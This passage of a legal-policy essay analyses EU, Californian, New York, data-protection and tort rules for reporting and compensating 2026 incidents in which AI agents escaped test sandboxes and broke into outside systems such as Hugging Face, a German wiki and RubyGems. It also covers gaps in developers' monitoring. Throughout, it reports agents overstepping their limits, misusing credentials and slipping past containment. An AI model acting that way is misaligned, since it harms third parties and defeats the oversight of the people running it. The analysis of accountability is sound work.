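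One example shows how the laws differ. A developer is testing an unreleased research model that it uses internally. The model escapes its sandbox, enters a company's servers and copies private code, but nobody is hurt. This is close to what happened at Hugging Face, except that one of the two models involved there was already on sale.

### The EU duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Models with systemic risk are, broadly, the most capable ones on the EU market. Providers must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

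Article 55 doesn't set a number of days. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supply the deadlines. Providers can sign this voluntary code and follow it to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory has to send its first report within:

- two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack
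- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the signatory must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so the five-day limit would have expired on 25 July. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

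The first report must identify the victim, the harm and the chain of events. The AI Office therefore receives much of what the victim would want to know, but neither Article 55 nor the code's reporting rules require anyone to tell them.

Signatories to the code agree to tell third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the developer or the AI Office. This would have been of limited use to the moderators of the German wiki, who would first have had to work out whose agents were posting there.

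### Does the EU duty cover an unreleased model?

The code supports reporting what happened in the example. It applies across "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. It also covers versions of a model with few or no safeguards, so switching off the filters for a test doesn't exempt a developer from reporting.

Article 2 of the Act itself excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that the duties for general-purpose models should apply once a model is on the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply to the summer's test incidents. It also cites a Commission official who told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test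 environment and this affects the EU market.

The official's view fits the exclusion's likely purpose better than it fits the wording. Legislators can exempt laboratory work because it rarely affects anyone else, and that reason no longer applies once the model is on another company's servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets up to gather data about a system, which doesn't describe an accidental escape. The official's condition also leaves it unclear whether a break-in at a company with no European business would count.

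The kind of harm causes another problem. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list does not include cyberattacks, and under the code's glossary the Act's definition prevails over any other interpretation. A developer could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only when a cyberattack also causes one of the listed harms. Copying private code leaves the owner with the original, so it isn't obviously harm to property, even though the code is no longer secret and the owner may spend a great deal checking its systems.

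The more natural reading of the code is that a serious cyberattack is reportable in itself. Samwald and colleagues gave such attacks their own deadline and ask readers to interpret the code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. But a voluntary code can't widen the Act, so a signatory may have promised to report more than the law requires. It is unclear what the Commission could do if the signatory broke only that promise.

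Lawyers noticed early that it was unclear which incidents developers must report under the EU AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the compliance consultant Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required a report OpenAI had already filed.

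The Hugging Face case is easier to decide than the example because one of the models was on sale. If only the research prototype had broken in, Hugging Face could have suffered the same harm, but OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it owed no report. It remains unsettled whether the Act covers the example, because no authority has publicly ruled on the testing exclusion or on whether a cyberattack must be reported if it causes no other listed harm.

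### California: unreleased models count, but most breaches do not

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the developer has released it. The total includes the computing used to train an earlier model that the new one is built on, so a small research project based on a large model can qualify. The state's reporting form must also include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

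A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. An event qualifies if it is one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
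- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The provision on loss of control doesn't apply to the example because nobody was hurt, although it seems written for a model that escapes its sandbox. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that evade their developer's control, but only when the risk is of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Copying one company's private code would almost never do that much harm.

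Only the provision on deception can apply without an actual injury or a catastrophe. It exempts evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", which could matter if the model in the example had also hidden its activity from the developer's monitors. The developer might argue that the exemption applies because it had told the model to get past security controls. This argument is weak if the test was about attacking a simulated target, because such a test was not designed to make the model deceive the developer. Even without the exemption, the developer would have to report the deception only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This too is unsettled, because there is no public ruling. The example as given involves no deception, so California requires no report.

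### New York: a shorter deadline for the same events

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, in almost the same words, so the example isn't reportable in New York either.

This is narrower than the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025. That version also covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Whether it covered the example would at least have been a serious question. New York replaced that definition to be consistent with California, but the earlier one was better suited to agents.

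New York's reporting deadline is an improvement on California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

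IRMI, which publishes guidance for the insurance industry, notes that the Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If a Californian developer runs an unreleased model on computers in California, the Act might not apply, even if the model breaks into a New York company. The developer could argue that the model was operating in California and only its commands reached New York.

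### What happens to the state reports

If a developer's model breaks into a company's systems, neither California nor New York requires the developer to tell that company, and the company can't obtain the report through a public-records request. California can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, though legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). New York's office can send reports to other government bodies. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, but a victim probably couldn't recognise its own case in them.

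Some of this confidentiality is reasonable, since a developer may write more openly if competitors can't read its report. But that doesn't justify withholding the relevant facts from the company whose servers the model entered.

That company can at least file its own report, because both states let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. An outsider's report is also likely to be less informative, since the outsider may not know which model was involved or whether anyone was supervising it.

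### Data-protection law and the breached company

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sometimes requires organisations to warn people affected by a personal data breach. Such breaches include unauthorised access to personal data as well as its loss or disclosure. The GDPR's breach duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

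Article 33 requires the controller to notify its data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people concerned without undue delay. There are exceptions to this second duty, for instance if the data was encrypted and the intruder couldn't read it.

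In the example, the controller is the breached company. If the private code contains no personal data, the GDPR requires no notice. Code repositories often record the names and email addresses of the programmers who worked on them, but copying those details might pose little risk. The company would have to assess this itself, and would need the developer's records of what the model copied and where the copy went.

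The 72 hours also start only when the company becomes aware of the breach. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing until Anthropic wrote to them. If Anthropic had stayed silent, a company in that position might never have known that it had anyone to warn. A developer's voluntary notice can therefore trigger a legal duty, and if that notice is late, everyone who depends on it finds out later.

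The GDPR contains one duty to tell another organisation directly about a breach. A "processor", such as a hosting company that stores data on a customer's behalf, must inform the customer without undue delay. This duty relies on the contract between them. An AI developer whose agent breaks into a victim's systems is not the victim's processor, so the duty doesn't apply to it.

A developer might become a controller of personal data that its agent has copied onto the developer's own systems, because the developer set the agent's task and now decides whether to keep or delete the data. The case against treating it as a controller is that it never decided to collect the data and may not know the data is there. If the developer did count as a controller, Article 14 could require it to inform the people concerned, normally within a month, though there are exceptions. The question remains unsettled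 because there has been no ruling on a break-in by an AI agent.

The law is clearer when agents expose data that the developer already held. If any of the user images that OpenAI's agents posted on hosting sites showed people the GDPR protects, OpenAI would ordinarily be the controller, and would then have to decide within the usual time limits whether to notify the authority and the people shown.

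### Rules for critical infrastructure

Cybersecurity laws also make the breached organisation responsible for reporting. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. An organisation that suffers a significant incident must send a national authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. Where appropriate, it must also tell its customers if the incident is likely to disrupt their service.

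In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires covered organisations to report a substantial incident to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours. The duty depends on a final rule from CISA, which postponed its target date for that rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

These laws put the duty to report on the victim because the intruder is normally a criminal who will not report the crime. Legislators therefore had little reason to write a rule for an intruder that is a lawful business with full logs and a legal department, such as an AI developer whose agent breaks into a server. The EU code comes closest to such a rule, because its two-day deadline for reporting disruption of critical infrastructure applies to the developer.

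The table applies each law to the example. None of these laws makes the developer tell the breached company.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Is the example reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code | Developer | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Unsettled |
| SB 53 | Developer | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
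| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developer | 72 hours | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No |
| GDPR Article 33 | Breached company, as controller | 72 hours where feasible | Data-protection authority | Only if the breach involved personal data and may put people at risk |
| GDPR Article 34 | Breached company, as controller | Without undue delay | People whose data was involved | Only if the risk to them is high |
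| NIS2 | Breached company | 24 hours for an early warning | National authority or response team | Only if the company is in a covered sector and the incident is significant |
| US critical-infrastructure act | Breached company | 72 hours, once the final rule applies | CISA | Only if the company is covered and the incident is substantial |

### Was there really no standard?

After the story about the German wiki broke, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation and deployment. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's statement covered cases that look nothing like a security incident but still reveal something about how models behave.

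By signing the EU code in 2025, OpenAI agreed to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, report them by fixed deadlines and keep the records for at least five years. The code also specifies what each report must contain. Guidance on these requirements was available six months before OpenAI's agents first managed to write to the wiki. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarised the deadlines in November 2025, and the Commission published a standard reporting form that month, according to Bénin Web TV's *l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*.

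OpenAI is right on the narrower point that misalignment doesn't always have to be reported. The code is about serious incidents, and a model can be misaligned without causing one. If an agent invents earnings figures for a user, for example, its developer doesn't normally have to report this to the AI Office. The code does mention near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It asks signatories to include patterns of near misses in their reports about serious incidents, but doesn't require a separate report for each one.

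The wiki is a borderline case. The agents took over the site and made work for its moderators, but a hobbyists' wiki is not critical infrastructure, and unwanted posts that moderators can delete are hard to describe as serious harm to property. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site, which makes the code's cybersecurity category more relevant but doesn't show that any breach was serious.

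OpenAI's statement is therefore fair about misalignment in general, but it is a poor excuse when agents attack other people's systems. OpenAI had a form, a deadline and a recipient for reporting those incidents. If it was unsure whether an incident was serious enough, it could have asked the AI Office or sent a short report. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer might still worry about how others will use what it writes, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice.

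### What the Commission has done

The Commission has not announced any finding that a developer broke the reporting rules. It confirmed on 1 September that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers under its new powers, according to EFE. Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models, because it thought the information they had volunteered was insufficient. The Commission can make such a request informally or through a binding decision, and it was not publicly known which it had used with these two companies.

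Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Commission's confirmation of 7 September referred only to "an incident report", which could mean a report on either the wiki incident or the Hugging Face intrusion. EFE and Bénin Web TV took it to be about the wiki, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion and not the wiki incident.

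The Commission was more definite about an incident involving the software registry RubyGems. A spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Outside researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about exploiting flaws.

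Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, as the Hugging Face intrusion appears to be its most serious known incident. The interpretation matters in the RubyGems case. On OpenAI's account, there was probably nothing serious to report. The researchers describe an attempted cyberattack, but the code's five-day deadline applies to breaches, and a failed attempt might count only as a near miss. The Commission could make future cases much easier by publishing a decision on this one, even if it concluded that OpenAI owed no report.

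California's confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to tell whether any developer has reported the 2026 incidents. The first official summary is due in 2027 and will not name companies. A summary showing no incidents would be weak evidence that developers had behaved well, because most of the break-ins described so far would not have met the state's definition of a reportable incident.

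### Adding the victim as a recipient

Legislators could close the most important gap with a small change. They could require a developer to tell a system's owner directly when the developer has good reason to believe that its model entered the system without permission, even if no one was injured and the model was not on sale. The GDPR's rule for processors is a useful precedent because it already requires one organisation to tell another about a breach promptly and leaves the recipient to decide what to do next.

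The authority could instead forward the developer's report to the owner. That would help when the developer can't find the owner, but it adds a step during which evidence can disappear, and the AI Office has to follow the Act's confidentiality rules. It also wouldn't work when the incident isn't reportable, as in the example in both states. A duty to notify the owner directly would add little work for a developer, which has to establish most of the same facts to write a regulatory report or repair its own sandbox.

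## Who is liable for damage that nobody ordered?

Suppose a small Californian company notices strange activity on its network and pays a security firm $50,000 to investigate. The intruder opened some private files but destroyed nothing. A month later, a developer writes to say that the intruder was its AI agent, which had gone outside the limits of a cyber evaluation, and that no employee had told it to target the company. The company may want the developer to reimburse it as well as explain what happened. Several areas of law might make the developer pay, but judges and legislators developed them with other kinds of harm in mind.

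### Computer-crime law

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly did what the agent did would have committed a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Act also lets victims sue, generally if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. Those losses can include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, so the small company's $50,000 looks recoverable. But the Supreme Court remarked in 2021 that the Act's definition of loss focuses on technological harms such as corrupted files, and some lower courts have since read that definition narrowly.

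The company would have more trouble proving that anyone broke the Act. The main hacking offences require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation, and the developer's staff meant the agent to attack only a simulated target. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that a US company is liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, while under English law liability depends on whether a senior manager was acting within their authority. Both systems require a human with a guilty mind, and an AI model is neither an employee nor a manager. It is also hard to treat the developer as an accomplice, because secondary liability, as Just Security describes it, covers people who help or encourage others to commit a crime, and here no other person committed one.

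Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that recklessness may be enough, citing a provision of the CFAA that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. In their view, a developer may have been reckless if it switched off a capable model's safeguards and left the model connected to the outside world. That describes some of the 2026 tests fairly well, but the provision still requires the access to be intentional. The Act also defines damage as impairment of data or systems, and the small company suffered none.

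Their two precedents don't quite fit either. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and did more harm than he intended. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintended effects on a car. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche chose to send the update, whereas a developer whose agent gets out of a sandbox hasn't chosen to reach anybody. The CFAA also excludes civil claims over negligently designed software, and a developer would certainly cite that exclusion.

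California's own hacking law suits the company better. It lets a system's owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, which is what the $50,000 paid for, and the court may add legal fees. However, the law applies only if the access was "knowing". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, is testing this requirement in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 29 September. LASST alleges that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

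Wilful blindness usually means somebody believed a fact was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. LASST could point to OpenAI's decision to let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. But OpenAI maintains that the alert gave no sign of an outside victim, and failing to investigate is different from deliberately avoiding finding out. LASST's case would be much easier to make if staff had seen an agent on an outside party's server and let it continue.

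Lotz also notes a California law, signed in 2025, that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. The claimant must still prove the rest of the claim, including the defendant's knowledge where the hacking law requires it.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to a similar result. Its basic offence requires a person to intend to access a program or data and to know that the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person had a particular computer in mind, but an evaluator who thinks its agent is attacking a practice network doesn't know that the access is unauthorised. The Act also gives victims no right to sue.

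### Negligence and purely financial loss

Negligence doesn't require intent. The company would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of damage that courts compensate.

Carelessness is fairly easy to argue in the Irregular incidents, since a check of the network would have revealed the open connection. Proving causation is manageable too once a developer has admitted that the agent was its own. The developer may reply that the company used a weak password, but in California this would normally reduce the award rather than defeat the claim. If an evaluator shares the blame, the company can generally collect the full $50,000 from either the developer or the evaluator and leave them to settle their shares.

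The kind of damage is a bigger obstacle to compensation. Courts in the United States and England often refuse to compensate purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. In a 1966 English case, cattle markets had closed after a virus allegedly escaped from a foot-and-mouth research institute. The judge held that auctioneers could not recover their lost income because they owned none of the animals at risk. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents out. The court worried that there would be no sensible way to limit liability, because the financial effects of such a leak spread through the whole local economy.

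That worry applies much less to the small company. The agent entered its servers, so the company is more like the owner of a sick cow than the auctioneers. The company could argue that entering a computer without permission is itself an interference with property, but Californian precedent makes this difficult. In 2003 the state's supreme court held that a former employee had not trespassed on Intel's computers by emailing thousands of its staff, because the emails neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked.

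California allows exceptions where the two sides have a "special relationship". Judges consider several factors, including how foreseeable the harm was and whether the defendant's activity was meant to affect the claimant. A company that an agent found by accident would struggle to show the second. Oddly, the company might have a better claim if the agent had wiped a disk, even if the investigation had cost the same.

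An outsider may also be unable to sue a foreign government's evaluator in their own country's courts. In 2017 a US appeal court rejected an American's claim that Ethiopia had installed spyware on his computer, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. A US court might reject an American maintainer's claim against AISI for the same reason, and the maintainer would then have to sue in the UK.

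### What a developer should have seen coming

A court judging negligence asks what a reasonable organisation in the defendant's position would have expected at the time, and those expectations changed quickly in 2026.

| Decision | What was already known | Could the organisation say that harm to outsiders was unforeseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| May: Google's model takes part in Irregular's tests | None of the 2026 break-ins was public | Perhaps, though anyone could have checked whether the test was offline |
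| 7 July: OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations | Nothing was public, but OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over the package service | With difficulty |
| 25 July: AISI begins its test with open internet access | OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face intrusion four days earlier | With more difficulty |
| 20 October: Trajectory Labs starts agents searching for Epoch AI's answers | Incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI were public | Hardly |

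Trajectory could point out that its test had nothing to do with hacking and that Google's safeguards were on. But by October OpenAI had published cases in which ordinary research tasks led agents to misuse other people's credentials.

OpenAI's private knowledge in July is relevant to its liability even though outsiders had not yet heard of the trouble. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI saw the signs and ignored them, its conduct was closer to recklessness than to carelessness, and the state will need the company's internal records to show whether it saw them.

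Public incidents make later claims easier against every developer, including those that had no part in them. A developer that doesn't disclose an incident still knows about it, and a claimant can ask for its records once a lawsuit is under way. Secrecy protects the developer mainly because the victims don't learn whom to sue, which is a reason to require developers to notify them.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to lower safeguards, including who approved it and what containment the company relied on, because a documented risk analysis can defeat an allegation of recklessness. The record helps only if the developer acted on it. If a memo lists an internet link as a danger and the developer runs the test with the link open, the other side can use the memo as evidence.

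Tort law (the law of civil wrongs) often treats a result as intended if the defendant knew it was substantially certain. For example, an evaluator that repeated AISI's July test with Mythos 5 hundreds of times could be almost sure of affecting somebody. But courts are reluctant to find intent from statistics about unidentified victims, so the argument for intent would be strongest where the developer knew which website its agents kept returning to.

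### Is a cyber evaluation abnormally dangerous?

Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. US courts apply it to a small number of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Many of them use six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law:

- how great the risk of harm is
- how serious the harm is likely to be
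- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether the place is suitable for it
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued that developing frontier AI belongs in the same legal class as keeping wild animals, according to Tech Policy Press. Under strict liability, the owner of an escaped tiger pays for the damage it does, however good the cage was. The comparison suits cyber evaluations rather well because they also rely on containment, few organisations run them, and strangers bear the risk. Strict liability would make developers consider whether to run a risky test at all, while negligence law focuses on how carefully they ran it.

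Weil has also argued for punitive damages when a small accident reveals a risk of a catastrophe too large to compensate for. An intrusion that cost $50,000 might qualify, but a court would have to accept that the agent could plausibly have caused far greater harm.

Developers have a good answer on the third factor. Anthropic says none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. If ordinary care would have prevented the harm, the activity isn't dangerous in the required sense, and negligence is the natural claim. This answer is weaker for AISI's test, because AISI deliberately kept the connection open and could have protected strangers only by closing it.

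Opponents of strict liability can also argue that developers may run fewer useful tests if they must pay for every accident. The size of this effect depends on what the rule covers. If developers were strictly liable for accidents in tests but liable only for careless ones after release, they would have a reason to test less and release sooner. Strict liability in both cases would avoid this.

Even a court that agreed with Weil might not help the small company. A newer version of the Restatement limits the rule to activities with a highly significant risk of physical harm, and US courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss under strict liability as well.

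### Product liability after 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by their defective products, even if nobody proves fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the summer's incidents.

The small company couldn't use the directive even if it were European and the intrusion happened next year, because only natural persons (human beings) can claim. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for such purposes. It doesn't cover the cost of an investigation that finds no damage. It also doesn't cover a research prototype that the developer never put on the market or into service, and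 a prototype caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

A hobbyist would have a better claim if an agent running a released model wiped their personal website. They could claim for the lost data, unless they could restore it from a backup for free. If the agent posted spam on the site instead, they could not claim for the time spent deleting it. To succeed, they would have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Judges can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, which would help an outsider who has no access to the agent's logs.

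In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have given companies similar help with evidence when they sued for negligence over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In the United States, product liability generally covers only products that the defendant sold or supplied, and it too excludes most purely financial loss.

### The lawsuits so far

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement in July. As of 4 August, there was no information about any criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to a Russian account of a CNN interview with Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). Cohen and colleagues cite an executive order of 2 June that directs the US Attorney General to prioritise cases in which somebody uses AI to access a computer illegally. But the order does not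 change the definition of illegal access, so the problem of intent remains.

LASST was not itself hacked, so it has to explain why it can sue. It relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST claims it was harmed because it diverted resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, which makes this one more plausible. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit" and that Hugging Face is not involved in it.

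LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The small company couldn't use the Unfair Competition Law to recover its $50,000, because private claimants can recover only money or property that they had an interest in and that the defendant acquired from them. But the company could benefit indirectly if an appeal court ruled that a developer in OpenAI's position had "knowingly" gained access.

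In its own lawsuit, California alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is an interference with something the whole community relies on. The state argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The small company has the same grievance, but the lawsuit is unlikely to pay its bill. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists only an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, civil penalties (which go to public funds) and other equitable relief.

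The penalties may also be small. California seeks $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these as violations, the total would be $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI reportedly spends in a day searching its old records. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted misleading statements to customers. An injunction restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than either sum.

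OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the company also cited its technical report, an independent report and its notices to affected organisations, and that no court has tested the allegations.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, a small company with one lawyer could expect a long fight for the logs it needs.

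Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the intrusions became public. The complaint pleads negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but it is mainly about ChatGPT's users. In late September the state cited the Hugging Face, RubyGems and Australian incidents when it asked the court to prohibit developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). A judge could reasonably question whether a ban on development is relevant to a case about a consumer chatbot.

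### Official inquiries

Other authorities have sought information or opened investigations without suing. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley began investigating the Hugging Face breach in September, and Australia opened its own inquiry. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

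These inquiries don't decide claims for compensation, but they could help outsiders by making internal records public. For example, a published email about a missed warning might give a small claimant evidence of fault that they couldn't afford to look for themselves.

### Compensation without a lawsuit

Hugging Face has chosen to negotiate. In July Delangue asked OpenAI to release complete records of its agents' actions and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, according to Jacobs (2026) in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Delangue told CNN that the attack was a crime but that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers. Asked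 whether OpenAI had responded to the request for computing power, he said only that the talks were going well.

The computing power would go to developers and researchers working on security. It would not repay the users whose tokens the agents took, or the Modal customer whose application they occupied. Tech Policy Press points out that outsiders can't tell whether a company that doesn't sue has recovered its losses privately.

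The small company has less bargaining power. California's small-claims courts hear corporations' claims only up to $6,250, and an ordinary lawsuit with disputed questions of law and expert witnesses could easily cost more than $50,000. Most outsiders with losses of this size will therefore be paid only if the developer offers to pay.

Such an offer would be cheap for a large developer. If 100 organisations had each spent $50,000 on an investigation, the total would be $5 million, or about ten days of OpenAI's reported spending on its search. Many probably spent far less. Legislators could also make payment compulsory by extending the cost-recovery rule in California's hacking law to any developer whose agent enters a system without permission, even if nobody there knew. Some owners might inflate their bills, but the law already limits recovery to reasonable and necessary expenses.

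## What is owed to outsiders when a model is released?

It is fairly easy to argue that a developer should pay for damage done in its own tests, because the developer or an evaluator it hired runs the agents. After release, customers run the agents and share control with the developer. The developer trains the model, sets its safeguards and decides who may use it. The customer chooses the task and gives the agent its tools, credentials and permissions. Outside parties control only their own defences, such as passwords and software updates, and they may encounter agents run by thousands of customers.

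A developer that runs a model on its own servers can continue to monitor it for misbehavior after release. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build software on its models, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The agent doesn't wait for the review, so it may already have sent a message or deleted a file, which stopping the conversation won't undo. For some requests, the system can only send an alert. It doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's main interfaces, although other safety checks apply there.

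The alerts go to the customer, and the guide mentions no warning to anyone else. If an agent damages a stranger's website, the owner may hear nothing even if OpenAI's system detected the damage. The system also checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly, but an agent can do that and still harm other people. For example, if a customer told an agent to check a shop's prices every second, the agent could overload the shop's website by following the instruction.

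Developers' terms of service could require customers to notify anyone their agents have harmed, and developers could send the notice themselves if a customer doesn't. OpenAI cautions that its monitoring sometimes flags legitimate activity, so someone would have to confirm the harm first.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview first?

Developers can also protect outsiders through staged access, which means letting a small group use a model before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before similar models became common.

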